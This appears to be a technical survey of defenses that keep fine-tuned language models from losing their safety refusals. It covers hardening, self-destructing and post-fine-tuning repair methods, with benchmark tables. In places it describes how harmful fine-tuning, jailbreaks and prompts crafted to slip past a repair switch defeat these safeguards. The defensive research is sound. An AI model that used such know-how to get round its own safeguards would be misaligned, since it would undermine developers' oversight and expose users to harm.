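Rosati and colleagues tested how much the noise term adds. After their strongest attack, which used 10,000 harmful examples and a high learning rate, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 0.73. A version trained with only the other two terms scored 0.77, and one trained with the full method scored 0.12.

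RepNoise also worked against kinds of harm that the developer had left out of training, but only when the attacker's examples came from the same overall distribution as the developer's. It therefore meets the easier generalization condition but has not been shown to meet the harder one.

### Simulating the attack in advance

A developer who has harmful examples can also use them to rehearse an attack. The third template does this on a copy of the weights and penalizes what the attack achieves:

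minimize over θ: L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is θ after a simulated attack

#### Booster

Booster simulates a single step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, penalize the drop in L_harm that this step causes:

minimize over θ: L_safe(θ) + λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)], with θ′ = θ − α∇L_harm/‖∇L_harm‖

Suppose one simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.2, a drop of 0.8. With the default λ of 5, the penalty adds 4.0 to the training loss. If the same step from different weights lowered the harmful loss only to 2.9, the penalty would add 0.5. Training therefore moves the model toward weights from which a harmful step lowers the harmful loss only slightly.

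For a small step, the drop in harmful loss is approximately the step length α times the length of the gradient. With the default α of 0.1, a drop of 0.8 corresponds to a gradient of length 8. By reducing this drop, Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, which leaves an attacker only a small gradient to follow.

The procedure takes three passes per training step:

1. Compute the gradient of L_safe on a batch of refusals.
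2. Compute the gradient of L_harm on a batch of harmful answers.
3. Move a temporary copy of the weights a distance of 0.1 in the direction that lowers L_harm, and compute the gradient of L_harm again there.
4. Update the real weights with ∇L_safe(θ) + λ[∇L_harm(θ) − ∇L_harm(θ′)].

An exact calculation would also account for how θ′ changes with θ. This requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Booster omits them.

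Booster penalizes how fast the model learns harmful answers, regardless of how well it already predicts them. It penalizes a drop in loss from 1.5 to 1.4 as much as one from 3.0 to 2.9. In a test with 10% harmful data, the hardened model began with a lower loss on harmful answers than an ordinary safety-trained model, but its loss fell so slowly that after 2,000 steps it was well above the other model's.

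Booster lowered the harmful score after fine-tuning from 33.7% to 8.3% when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and from 61.7% to 25.5% when 20% was. This protection is substantial, but it weakens as the share of harmful data grows, which Huang and colleagues call a common weakness of hardening.

The method needs few harmful examples. With 50 in the simulation, the harmful score was 5.1%, although with 20 it was 54.0%. The results also depend heavily on the size of the simulated step. When Huang and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 0.5, the harmful score rose to 72.4%, compared with 31.8% with no simulated step. A badly chosen step size can therefore make a model easier to corrupt than an ordinary one.

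#### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduces TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates an attack of several fine-tuning steps rather than one. TAR starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as one that removes knowledge useful for building weapons. The safeguard doesn't have to survive fine-tuning at this stage. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps. The developer measures the attack's success along the way and updates the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

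What the developer measures makes a large difference. An obvious choice is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Maximizing it held back the simulated attacker only at the start of the run, and the attacker quickly recovered. TAR worked better when it maximized entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible words:

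entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A model with a four-word vocabulary can have a very high cross-entropy by being almost certain of a wrong word, but its entropy is highest only when it gives each word a probability of 0.25. After the model had trained toward high entropy for 750 rounds, the simulated attacker failed throughout its run.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, the more recent AntiDote (2026) trains a model against damaging LoRA updates generated from the model's own activations, so the attacks vary more than they would with a fixed routine. *Antibody* (2026) combines a penalty like Booster's with changes to the later fine-tuning, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Booster with Vaccine.

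### Making harmful training destroy the model

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing harmful knowledge can't work for long. They fine-tuned models protected by RepNoise and by another removal method on 500 harmful examples. The models were hard to corrupt at first, but after about 400 steps they fitted the harmful data about as well as an undefended model. Yi and colleagues blame the models' general ability to learn, which they say lets a capable model relearn harmful patterns from a few hundred examples even after the original knowledge is removed. On this view, a defense has to threaten that general ability.

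#### CTRAP

CTRAP does so with a simulated attack, so it shares Booster's template but has the opposite aim. Booster trains for a model that resists after the simulated step, and CTRAP trains for one that breaks:

minimize over θ: L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ))

L_collapse is the average of −log p(e) over every position in a set of ordinary conversations, where e is one fixed token, such as "error". A model that gives this token a probability of 0.5 has a collapse loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training applies this loss only to the displaced copy of the weights. The released model should converse normally but drift toward repeating that token if fine-tuning moves its weights in the harmful direction.

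Yi and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning triggered the collapse and harmless fine-tuning didn't. They also describe the collapse loss as rising during harmful fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because a collapsing model should have a lower collapse loss.

#### SEAM

The last template uses no simulated attack. It adds a term that ties progress on harmful data to damage on harmless data:

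minimize over θ: L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; harmful data, harmless data)

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, which implements this with gradients. Its coupling term is the cosine similarity between the gradient on harmful answers and the gradient on ordinary instructions. Training lowers this similarity, which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

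In a model with two weights, suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 2) and the harmless gradient is (−0.5, −1), so that their similarity is −1. An attacker who takes one step to lower the harmful loss, with a learning rate of 0.01, changes the weights by (−0.01, −0.02). The harmful loss falls by 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.05, but the harmless loss rises by 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.025, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks. A customer benefits from the same relationship, because a step that lowers the harmless loss raises the harmful one.

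A few steps of this kind may do too little damage to deter anyone. SEAM therefore also raises the model's loss on harmful data before release, which forces the attacker to take more steps and do more damage. A third term trains the model to refuse. Without it, the model's general performance fell almost to random guessing before any attack. When Wang and colleagues removed the coupling term instead, attacks no longer hurt general performance, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse under attack.

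The exact gradient of the coupling term again requires second derivatives, so SEAM estimates it by computing both gradients a second time at slightly shifted weights. Training with the term still took about three times as long as training without it.

Wang and colleagues attacked a hardened Llama-2-7b by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, its average score on four general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some of them. When fine-tuned on ordinary tasks instead, the hardened model performed about as well as the unhardened one.

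Wang and colleagues also tested generalization by hardening the model against seven categories of harm and attacking it with seven others. Strong attacks destroyed the model, as intended. The mildest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left general performance at 49.7%. They count a model as compromised when its harmfulness exceeds 10% and general performance exceeds 30%, so by their standard this attack narrowly succeeded.

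A fine-tuning service that uses self-destructing models might return a ruined one to the careless support firm, which has 100 harmful conversations among its 1,000. But when 20% of the training data was harmful, the model hardened with SEAM resisted the harmful examples without collapsing. Its general performance stayed at 50.8%, and its harmfulness rose only to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without hardening.

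#### SDD

SDD (self-degraded defense) creates a similar link through training examples alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) took harmful questions in 14 categories and paired each with a well-written answer to something else, so that a question about killing someone might receive instructions for making coffee. They drew the answers at random from public instruction datasets. They then checked every pair with a language model that compares meanings and replaced any answer that was too close to the question, such as a chemistry answer to a question about bombs. The roughly 8,000 pairs serve as ordinary fine-tuning data, with no change to the training algorithm.

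When an attacker trains a model to give harmful answers, its current answers to the same questions become less likely. Those answers are refusals in a normal model but fluent, helpful text in an SDD model. Chen and colleagues expect that suppressing such text will damage the model's ability to produce it in response to any prompt.

That last step is the doubtful one, because a model could in principle stop giving coffee instructions to would-be killers and still give them to everyone else. Chen and colleagues prove only that harmful fine-tuning lowers general ability under some conditions, and their proof uses a much simplified model of a network. Their experiments are more persuasive. After harmful fine-tuning, the hardened Llama-2-7b-Chat fell from 47.0% to 29.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. It rose to 49.1% after harmless fine-tuning. None of the hardened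 model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating after training on 100 harmful examples, compared with 80% of the undefended model's.

SDD's drawback is that the model behaves strangely even before anyone attacks it, answering harmful questions with irrelevant essays. Chen and colleagues built a variant that refuses first and then gives the irrelevant answer, and it protected about as well as the original.

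### The case for hardening and what it has to guess

Researchers who favor hardening stress that the developer does the extra computation only once. In tests of Booster, safety training took 1.86 hours with the method and 0.54 hours without it, while each customer's fine-tuning job took 0.10 hours either way. A defense that instead made each job 25% longer would add as much time after 53 jobs, and a large provider might run millions. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) gives this as the reason hardening was becoming the mainstream choice, but acknowledges that the existing methods were too fragile.

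Hardening a model beforehand doesn't always compare so favorably, since some defenses that act during fine-tuning add little overhead. In the same tests, Lisa, which alternates between training on safe examples and on the user's data, used about 5 gigabytes more memory per job but took no measurable extra time.

Hardening also requires no access to the customer's data, which matters if the data is confidential or if no filter can recognize the harm in it. The customer still uploads a file and receives a model, and hardening doesn't slow the model's responses. Wang and colleagues add that a provider can offer the same hardened model through a fine-tuning service or release its weights openly.

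These advantages all come from acting early, and so does the main weakness. The developer has to represent the attack in the loss before anyone has chosen the data, the learning rate or the number of steps. Each method's protection depends on a different guess:

| Method | Condition on which the protection depends |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Fine-tuning shifts activations no further than the perturbations used in training |
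| OASIS | The developer's harmful gradient points in much the same direction as the attacker's |
| RepNoise | The attacker's examples resemble the developer's |
| Booster | Real harmful steps resemble one simulated step from the released weights |
| TAR | The real attack resembles the simulated ones |
| CTRAP | Harmful training moves the weights in the simulated direction |
| SEAM | Harmful and harmless gradients stay opposed as the weights change |
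| SDD | Unlearning the irrelevant answers damages the model's other abilities |

*Antibody* says that a model hardened in advance may not be flexible enough to withstand attacks that use large learning rates or long training runs. An attacker who knows the defense could also target the specific assumption it relies on. Against SEAM, for example, an attacker might search for updates that teach harmful answers while preserving general ability. Wang and colleagues tried a few such attacks without breaking the defense, and they leave stronger ones to future work.

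Huang and colleagues accept in *Booster* that hardening may face attacks its designers didn't foresee, but they think research on it should continue. A fine-tuning service can anticipate attacks more easily because it can cap the learning rate and the number of passes over the data at values it has tested on the hardened model.

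## How is safety repaired after fine-tuning?

Repair begins with a model that fine-tuning has already damaged, so the provider doesn't have to predict the attack. Let θ₀ be the weights after safety training and Δθ the change that the customer's fine-tuning made to them. Repair adds a correction r:

θ_repaired = θ₀ + Δθ + r

The repaired model should refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the original model, θ₀, and do the customer's task about as well as the fine-tuned model, θ₀ + Δθ. Adding the correction r = −Δθ would restore every refusal, but it would also undo the fine-tuning and return the original model. A repair method therefore has to separate the part of Δθ that weakens refusals from the part that improves performance on the customer's task.

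*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for repairing a model after fine-tuning. If certain weights produce harmful answers, a provider can remove them regardless of the data, learning rate or number of passes that created them. Earlier defenses lacked this advantage, and four that the paper tested weakened when the learning rate was high or training was long. A company can also repair a downloaded model that it had no part in training.

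### Early methods: editing the weights

The repair methods of 2024 changed the weights directly, with little or no further training.

#### Safe LoRA

Developers of open models often publish two versions, a base model that only predicts text and a chat model that has also had safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract one from the other in each layer and treat the difference as the direction of safety:

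V = W_chat − W_base

They then project the customer's update ΔW onto the space that V spans, which keeps the part of the update that lies in that space and discards the rest:

ΔW_projected = CΔW, with C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Suppose a layer has only two weights, with V = (3, 4) and ΔW = (5, 0). Safe LoRA would keep the part of ΔW that lies along V, which is (1.8, 2.4), and drop the part at right angles to V, which is (3.2, −2.4).

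Projecting every layer would discard much of what the model had learned from the customer's data. Safe LoRA therefore measures the cosine similarity between each layer's update and its projection, and replaces the update with the projection only if the similarity is below a threshold. In the example, the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would trigger the replacement and a threshold of 0.5 would not. Llama-2-7b-Chat needed projection in about 11% of its layers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

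The exact matrix C took about 2.2 seconds to compute, so Hsu and colleagues also tried a shortcut, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which took less than a hundredth of a second. The shortcut scales each direction by how strongly safety training changed the weights along it, so it isn't a true projection. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model's average harmfulness, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, was 1.06 with the shortcut and 1.18 with the exact matrix.

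Safe LoRA needs no training or data, only the two sets of published weights. Its weak point is V, which also includes the changes the developer made to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, so the "safety" direction is partly a direction of general helpfulness. The threshold also needs careful tuning, and *SafeMERGE* (2025), which introduced a later repair method, tuned it between 0.1 and 1.0 when applying Safe LoRA to four models. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) builds on Safe LoRA by using the distance between an update and its projection as a sign of lost safety and a guide to pruning.

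#### Antidote

Antidote looks for individual weights that matter for harmful answers and sets them to zero. It borrows a score called Wanda, which engineers use to decide which weights they can delete when they compress a model. For weight wⱼ, with Xⱼ the input that the weight multiplies:

scoreⱼ = average over harmful examples of |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Suppose three weights are 0.5, −2.0 and 0.1, and the sizes of their inputs on harmful text are 4, 0.2 and 3. Multiplying each weight's magnitude by its input size gives scores of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3. If Antidote removes one weight, it removes the first, even though the second is four times as large in magnitude, because the second weight's input is very small on harmful text.

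Huang and colleagues computed the scores on 2,000 harmful examples and removed the top 20% of weights, or 5% for a model fine-tuned on math problems. The score uses only harmful examples, so weights that matter for all text also rank high. This may be why the gains were modest. Averaged over fine-tuning sets that were zero to 50% harmful, the harmful score was 73.5% without a defense and 60.9% with Antidote, while task accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. Pruning did not improve safety after fine-tuning on clean data, where the harmful score was 52.9% with it and 52.3% without.

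#### Panacea

*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from a crude repair, adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights. The harmful score fell as the noise increased, but task accuracy fell too. With the strongest noise, the model solved only 0.7% of grade-school math problems. A model that damaged may also be unable to write usable harmful instructions, so part of the apparent safety gain may be lost ability.

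Panacea replaces the random noise with a computed perturbation ε. Let g be the loss on the customer's file and h the loss on harmful answers that the provider holds. Training solves

maximize over w and ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ: λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w)

In words, the model should learn the customer's task while moving to weights from which a small push makes harmful answers much less likely. Each training step has four parts:

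1. Compute the gradient of g on a batch of the customer's examples.
2. Compute the gradient of h on a batch of harmful answers, and scale it to length ρ to get ε = ρ∇h/‖∇h‖.
3. Compute the gradient of h again at w + ε.
4. Update w to lower g and to widen the gap between h(w + ε) and h(w).

In Panacea, the provider adds the perturbation ε to the weights after the last step and deploys the result. Vaccine computes its perturbation with the same formula but applies it to activations, and only during safety training.

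The objective measures the customer's loss, g, at w, before the push to w + ε, so task accuracy is preserved only if ε does little harm to the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, average harmful scores fell by up to 21.2% and task accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

Papers class Panacea as a post-fine-tuning defense, but the provider has to compute ε, the perturbation added to the model's weights, during fine-tuning. Panacea therefore depends on the training run that produced the model and can't be used on a finished model from elsewhere, so it lacks the main advantages of repair.

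### Retraining on a single safe example

A more obvious repair is to repeat some of the safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues objected in their 2024 survey that doing this after every fine-tuning job costs too much and may undo the customer's changes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) later found in *Safety at One Shot* that retraining on one example was often enough.

They first collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama-2 write a refusal for each. To choose among these candidates, let θ_s be the fine-tuned model after further training on example s. The best example is the one that minimizes

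KL_harm(θ₀, θ_s) + KL_task(θ₀ + Δθ, θ_s)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two models' probabilities for the same answers differ. The formula uses it to measure how well a repair meets its two aims. KL_harm is small if the repaired model responds to harmful prompts as the original model did, and KL_task is small if it responds to the customer's prompts as the fine-tuned model did.

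The winning example pairs the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short refusal. The repair trains the model on this one example for ten passes and takes one or two minutes on a GPU. The table gives attack success rates for models that the researchers first fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
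| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | 0.955 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.236 | 0.985 | 0.164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.121 | 0.988 | 0.100 |

After the repair, Mistral still complied with about one in six harmful requests, compared with almost one in four before the attack. The repair also worked when the attacker had included the same question with a harmful answer in the fine-tuning data. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples, and the repair lowered its score on the queries only from 97.3 to 97.1.

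How well the repair works depends on the example used. After the same kind of attack on Llama-2, the attack success rate was 0.164 when the example was a refusal to write malware, 0.152 when it was a refusal to give personal financial advice, and zero when it was a general refusal. Adding more examples improved safety little and reduced task performance.

#### Why one example might be enough

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by applying singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by size, to the gradient on a safe example. In Llama 3.1, the top 20 directions, out of thousands, accounted for 92% of the gradient's energy (the sum of the squared sizes). They conclude that safety depends on a few directions, which a single example can cover.

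Part of this finding would hold for any short text, because a weight matrix's gradient on one example is a sum with one term per token and so can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens. Better evidence is that the main directions of the winning example's gradient overlapped by 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the model, with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set (1 would be complete overlap). One general refusal therefore pushes the model in much the same direction as hundreds of refusals would.

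The researchers also prove that the number of training steps needed for repair grows with the number of important directions, not with the size of the model. The proof assumes rather than shows that there are few important directions, but experimental results are consistent with it. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) suggests why a small patch can leave other abilities unaffected. Safety training with LoRA produced changes nearly at right angles to the main directions of the model's existing weights, with similarities usually below 0.1, compared with generally above 0.4 for full-parameter safety training.

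One variant of the patch, which adds the main safety directions directly to the weights, was useful only with a multiplier of roughly 1.0 to 1.2. At 0.8 or below, the model still gave many harmful answers, and above 1.2 it refused harmless requests.

#### How far this answers the objection

One-shot repair largely removes the objection that repair takes too much computing. It takes a minute or two, much less than most fine-tuning jobs. Zhang, He and colleagues used the same example throughout their main experiments, so a provider wouldn't need to search for a new one for each customer. Their results also suggest that repaired models keep their customization.

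A provider can't assume that repair with one example will restore safety after every kind of fine-tuning. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, tested one-shot repair as a competitor to its own method, using Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned with 10% harmful data. The repaired model had a harmful score of 3.9% after LoRA fine-tuning, but 51.1% after full-parameter fine-tuning. In the full-parameter test, the repair preserved the customer's changes, with task accuracy at 93.5%, but left much of the damage. The paper gives no harmful score for an undefended model in that test, so it isn't clear how much the repair improved safety.

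### SLDR: repairing only some of the answers

To protect customization, SLDR (Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing) trains a small repair adapter and switches it on only when a query looks malicious.

Before the customer's job, the provider scores each layer of the original model with a probe like LARF's, which counts refusals of harmless but risky-sounding prompts. If α is the fraction by which the probe strengthens or weakens the layer, the score is

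κ = max over α of (refusals when stronger − refusals when weaker) / α

A layer would score 200 if the model refused 60 prompts when the layer was strengthened by 10% and 40 when it was weakened by 10%, since (60 − 40)/0.1 = 200. LARF identifies only the layer with the most influence on refusals, while SLDR also keeps the score's sign. In Llama 3.1, strengthening layer 13 increased refusals (a score of +200), while strengthening layer 12 reduced them (−185).

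After fine-tuning, the provider trains a LoRA adapter on the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The other layers keep the weights from the customer's fine-tuning.

The provider also needs a rule for switching the adapter on. It keeps N harmful and N harmless reference prompts and compares each new query x with them, using the activations r from the highest-scoring layer:

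S(x) = (1/N) Σ [cos(r(x), r(harmfulᵢ)) − cos(r(x), r(harmlessᵢ))]

If a query has an average similarity of 0.62 to the harmful prompts and 0.55 to the harmless ones, S is 0.07. The adapter turns on whenever S is above zero, and otherwise the fine-tuned model answers without repair.

In the main test, SLDR lowered the harmful score from 11.4% to zero and left accuracy on film reviews unchanged at 92.43%. It also had the lowest harmful scores in its creators' comparison with other defenses. Accuracy didn't change because SLDR turns on its repair adapter only for queries that look malicious, and film reviews don't. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues left the adapter on for every query, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.4% on film reviews and from 84.3% to 72.7% on sorting news articles.

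This is a reasonable trade-off if harm comes only from requests that look harmful. But if the support firm's model has picked up dangerous advice from the old forum and gives it in reply to an innocent question about an overheating battery, the adapter would probably stay off. Testers wouldn't see the problem in harmful scores, because they measure those on harmful prompts.

The evidence for repairing those two layers rather than others is also weak. An adapter on the other layers gave a harmful score of 0.9% on Qwen2.5 and 0.2% on Mistral, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% for the chosen pair. Differences this small could come from the random seed. Much of SLDR's advantage probably comes from the switch.

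The switch worked perfectly when it had to tell openly harmful requests from news articles, which is an easy test. Jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, are harder:

| Llama 3.1 model | Harmful requests in Zulu | Handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuned, no defense | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with SLDR | 61.5% | 15.5% |

The weakness in Zulu existed before fine-tuning, so a repair method didn't cause it. SLDR undid only about half of the damage on the handwritten jailbreaks. The SLDR paper acknowledges that its tests didn't include prompts designed to keep the score below zero. Such prompts would give an attacker the unrepaired model.

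SLDR takes little time to run. Scoring all the layers was a one-time step that took 22 minutes, and the switch added about 0.02 seconds, or roughly 6%, to each answer. SLDR also worked after full-parameter fine-tuning, with a harmful score of 1.1%.

### Repairing a model of unknown origin

What a company can do with a model it has downloaded depends on what else it has.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs besides the fine-tuned model |
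|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | The customer's update, in some layers | Base and chat versions of the original model |
| Antidote | Weights that matter most for harmful text | Harmful examples |
| Panacea | All the trained weights | Harmful examples and control of the fine-tuning |
| One-shot patch | All the trained weights | One well-chosen refusal |
| SLDR | Two layers, for some queries | The original model, safe examples, reference prompts and control of every query |

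The company usually won't know how the previous owner trained the model. If Antidote's argument is right, this shouldn't matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* by damaging and then repairing models with every combination of six training methods.

Four of the methods are supervised, which means that the model learns to imitate given answers. They are LoRA and three relatives, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, all of which train a small number of added parameters. The other two, DPO and ORPO, learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO (direct preference optimization) minimizes

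−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave at the start, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly the ratios affect the loss, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.22. DPO rewards only the change in relative probability, while ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer.

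The researchers took 390 harmful questions from an earlier study of jailbreaks, added a compliant answer and a refusal to each, and used them to damage the safety of four models: Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They then repaired the damaged versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with two public safety datasets. Three classifiers judged the answers to 1,900 new harmful questions by majority vote, and four standard tests of knowledge, math, reading and common sense measured usefulness.

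ORPO did the most damage, raising the average harmful score from 29% to 75%. Of the six methods, only ORPO thoroughly broke Gemma 2, raising its harmful score from 2% to 80%. LoRA needed the least data, compromising Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 with 13 examples.

DPO restored safety best overall, except in models damaged by fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA, an exception that matters because LoRA is so common. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that with supervised training and ORPO, a model copies the wording of the safe answers it sees, while with DPO it learns a more general preference for safe answers over unsafe ones.

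DPO also reduced usefulness the most. The loss was notable for Llama 3.1, while Gemma 2 changed little. Other methods could reduce usefulness too. In one case, repairing a Llama 3.1 model with LoRA lowered its average score on the four tests from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this drop to LoRA's effect on instruction-following, since a correct answer still fails a test if it isn't in the required format. Such answers would also cause problems for customers whose software expects a fixed format.

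Some repairs made models less safe. Most of the methods had failed to damage Gemma 2, and repairing these still-safe versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO raised their harmful scores. The same sometimes happened with Llama 3.1 models that IA3 or DPO had barely damaged. A company should therefore test a downloaded model both before and after repairing it.

These results weaken but do not refute Antidote's argument. A company can still attempt a repair without knowing how someone trained the model, but how well the repair works depends on that training. One-shot repair's poor result after full-parameter fine-tuning also indicates this.

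A model's history also affects how well repair works. Zhang, Li and colleagues put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of damage and repair, using ORPO for both. Over the rounds, the model became harder to damage and harder to repair, and its usefulness declined modestly. Repair didn't return the model to its earlier state, even when they used the same 390 questions for damage and repair and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

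## Which defenses do best when they face the same attack?

Most defenses beat their rivals in at least one paper, but scores from separate papers can't show which defense is best because the tests differ in basic ways. Huang and colleagues tabulate these differences for nearly 40 defenses in their survey. The Booster, Lisa and Antidote papers start with a base model and add their own safety training, while the RepNoise, TAR and Safe LoRA papers start with models that a developer had already safety-trained. Some papers fine-tune with LoRA and others update all the weights. The attacks also differ, with SafeInstr tested only on benign data, TAR only on harmful data, and Booster and Lisa on both.

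These differences can affect the results as much as the defense does. In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples for safety training, far fewer than a developer would use. A model trained that lightly may lose its refusals sooner, so a harmful score of 5% on it could reflect a better defense than a score of 2% on a developer's chat model.

To rank defenses, one group has to test several of them on the same model, with the same data and the same judge. Three studies do this for many of the methods described above. In each, the researchers' own method came first overall, so the order of the other methods is better evidence than the margin by which the first one won.

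### Data-side defenses against repair

Zhang and colleagues, who created SLDR, compared four repair methods with two data-side defenses, Lisa and the Bayesian Data Scheduler. They also included STAR-DSS, which changes the training algorithm. STAR-DSS uses a safety classifier to rate each answer as it unfolds, then trains the model toward the safe parts and away from the unsafe ones.

Each method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B while the model learned to label film reviews from 1,000 examples. Harmful examples made up 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the data, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The table gives averages over those five shares, along with results for Mistral 7B with 10% harmful data. All figures are percentages.

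| Method | Type | Llama harmful score | Llama task accuracy | Mistral harmful score | Mistral task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | None | 11.54 | 92.39 | 49.40 | 95.18 |
| Lisa | Data-side | 1.70 | 74.17 | 12.80 | 84.86 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Data-side | 1.68 | 91.79 | 8.60 | 94.38 |
| STAR-DSS | Algorithm change | 1.52 | 85.48 | 7.40 | 60.78 |
| Antidote | Repair | 1.50 | 84.86 | 7.10 | 92.89 |
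| Panacea | Repair | 5.20 | 89.29 | 37.90 | 92.89 |
| One-shot repair | Repair | 4.14 | 90.55 | 15.10 | 92.78 |
| SLDR | Repair | 0.08 | 92.32 | 0.10 | 95.07 |

On Llama, the harmful scores for Lisa, the scheduler, STAR-DSS and Antidote lie within 0.2 points of each other and close to the original model's 1.5%. These differences are too small to rank the four defenses, because the scheduler's score alone ranged from 1.6% to 2.4% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the 10% test with four random seeds.

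The methods do differ in task accuracy. The original model labeled 70.6% of the reviews correctly, and undefended fine-tuning added about 22 percentage points. The scheduler kept 97% of that gain, Antidote 65% and Lisa only 16%.

The averages also don't show how the results change as the share of harmful data grows. Without a defense, the harmful score rose from 1.6% on a clean file to 20.9% when 20% of the data was harmful. With Panacea, it rose from 1.2% to 7.8%. With one-shot repair, it stayed between 3.4% and 4.7%, which is good protection at high shares but worse than no defense on the clean file. A provider that applied one-shot repair to every job would make some harmless models slightly less safe.

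Zhang and colleagues then raised the harmful share to 100% for three of the methods. The undefended model reached 36.7%, one-shot repair 8.0% and the scheduler 3.6%, while SLDR never exceeded 0.4%.

#### Where these results stop holding

The attacker's examples and the test questions in this study both came from BeaverTails, and the provider's safe examples came from an extended version of it. The scheduler lowered the harmful score from 11.4% to 1.6% on BeaverTails, but only from 12.5% to 11.0% on HarmBench, a different set of test questions. One-shot repair raised the HarmBench score to 17.5%. SLDR scored 1.5% on HarmBench, so its protection carried over to unfamiliar questions much better.

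SLDR had no lead on the handwritten jailbreaks, where it undid only about half of the damage. SLDR and the scheduler both scored 15.5%, with one-shot repair close behind at 17.1%. SLDR's near-zero scores therefore reflect how the model responds when people ask for harmful things openly.

The type of fine-tuning mattered even more. Full-parameter fine-tuning, which had already shown the weakness of one-shot repair, raised the scheduler's harmful score to 47.7%, an increase that would have been hard to predict from the LoRA results alone.

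This study included no hardening methods, so it can't show whether a provider would do better to prepare the model in advance.

### Data-side defenses against hardening

Hu and colleagues compared their Bayesian Data Scheduler with three hardening methods and with Lisa. They safety-trained a Llama-2-7B model, fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of the same film-review task, and judged its answers with the BeaverTails classifier. The table gives the harmful score at each harmful share and the average task accuracy, all in percent.

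| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 90.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 92.4 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 92.9 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 93.0 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 91.1 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 93.8 |

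The undefended and Booster scores at 10% and 20% exactly match those in the Booster paper. Hu and colleagues followed that paper's set-up and probably reused its results. If so, Booster at least ran with settings its creators chose.

Booster was clearly the best of the three hardening methods, and RepNoise gave little protection at any share of harmful data. All three weakened as that share grew, while the scheduler's score stayed almost level. At a share of 30%, Booster scored 40.6% and the scheduler 1.2%, where lower is safer. From 50% upward, Booster stayed above 75%, so the hardening had essentially failed.

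#### The number of harmful examples

Hu and colleagues also varied the size of the file. Setting those results beside the ones above suggests that Booster's protection depends more on the number of harmful examples than on their share:

| Harmful examples | Booster's score, with the file's size and harmful share | Booster's score with a different size and share |
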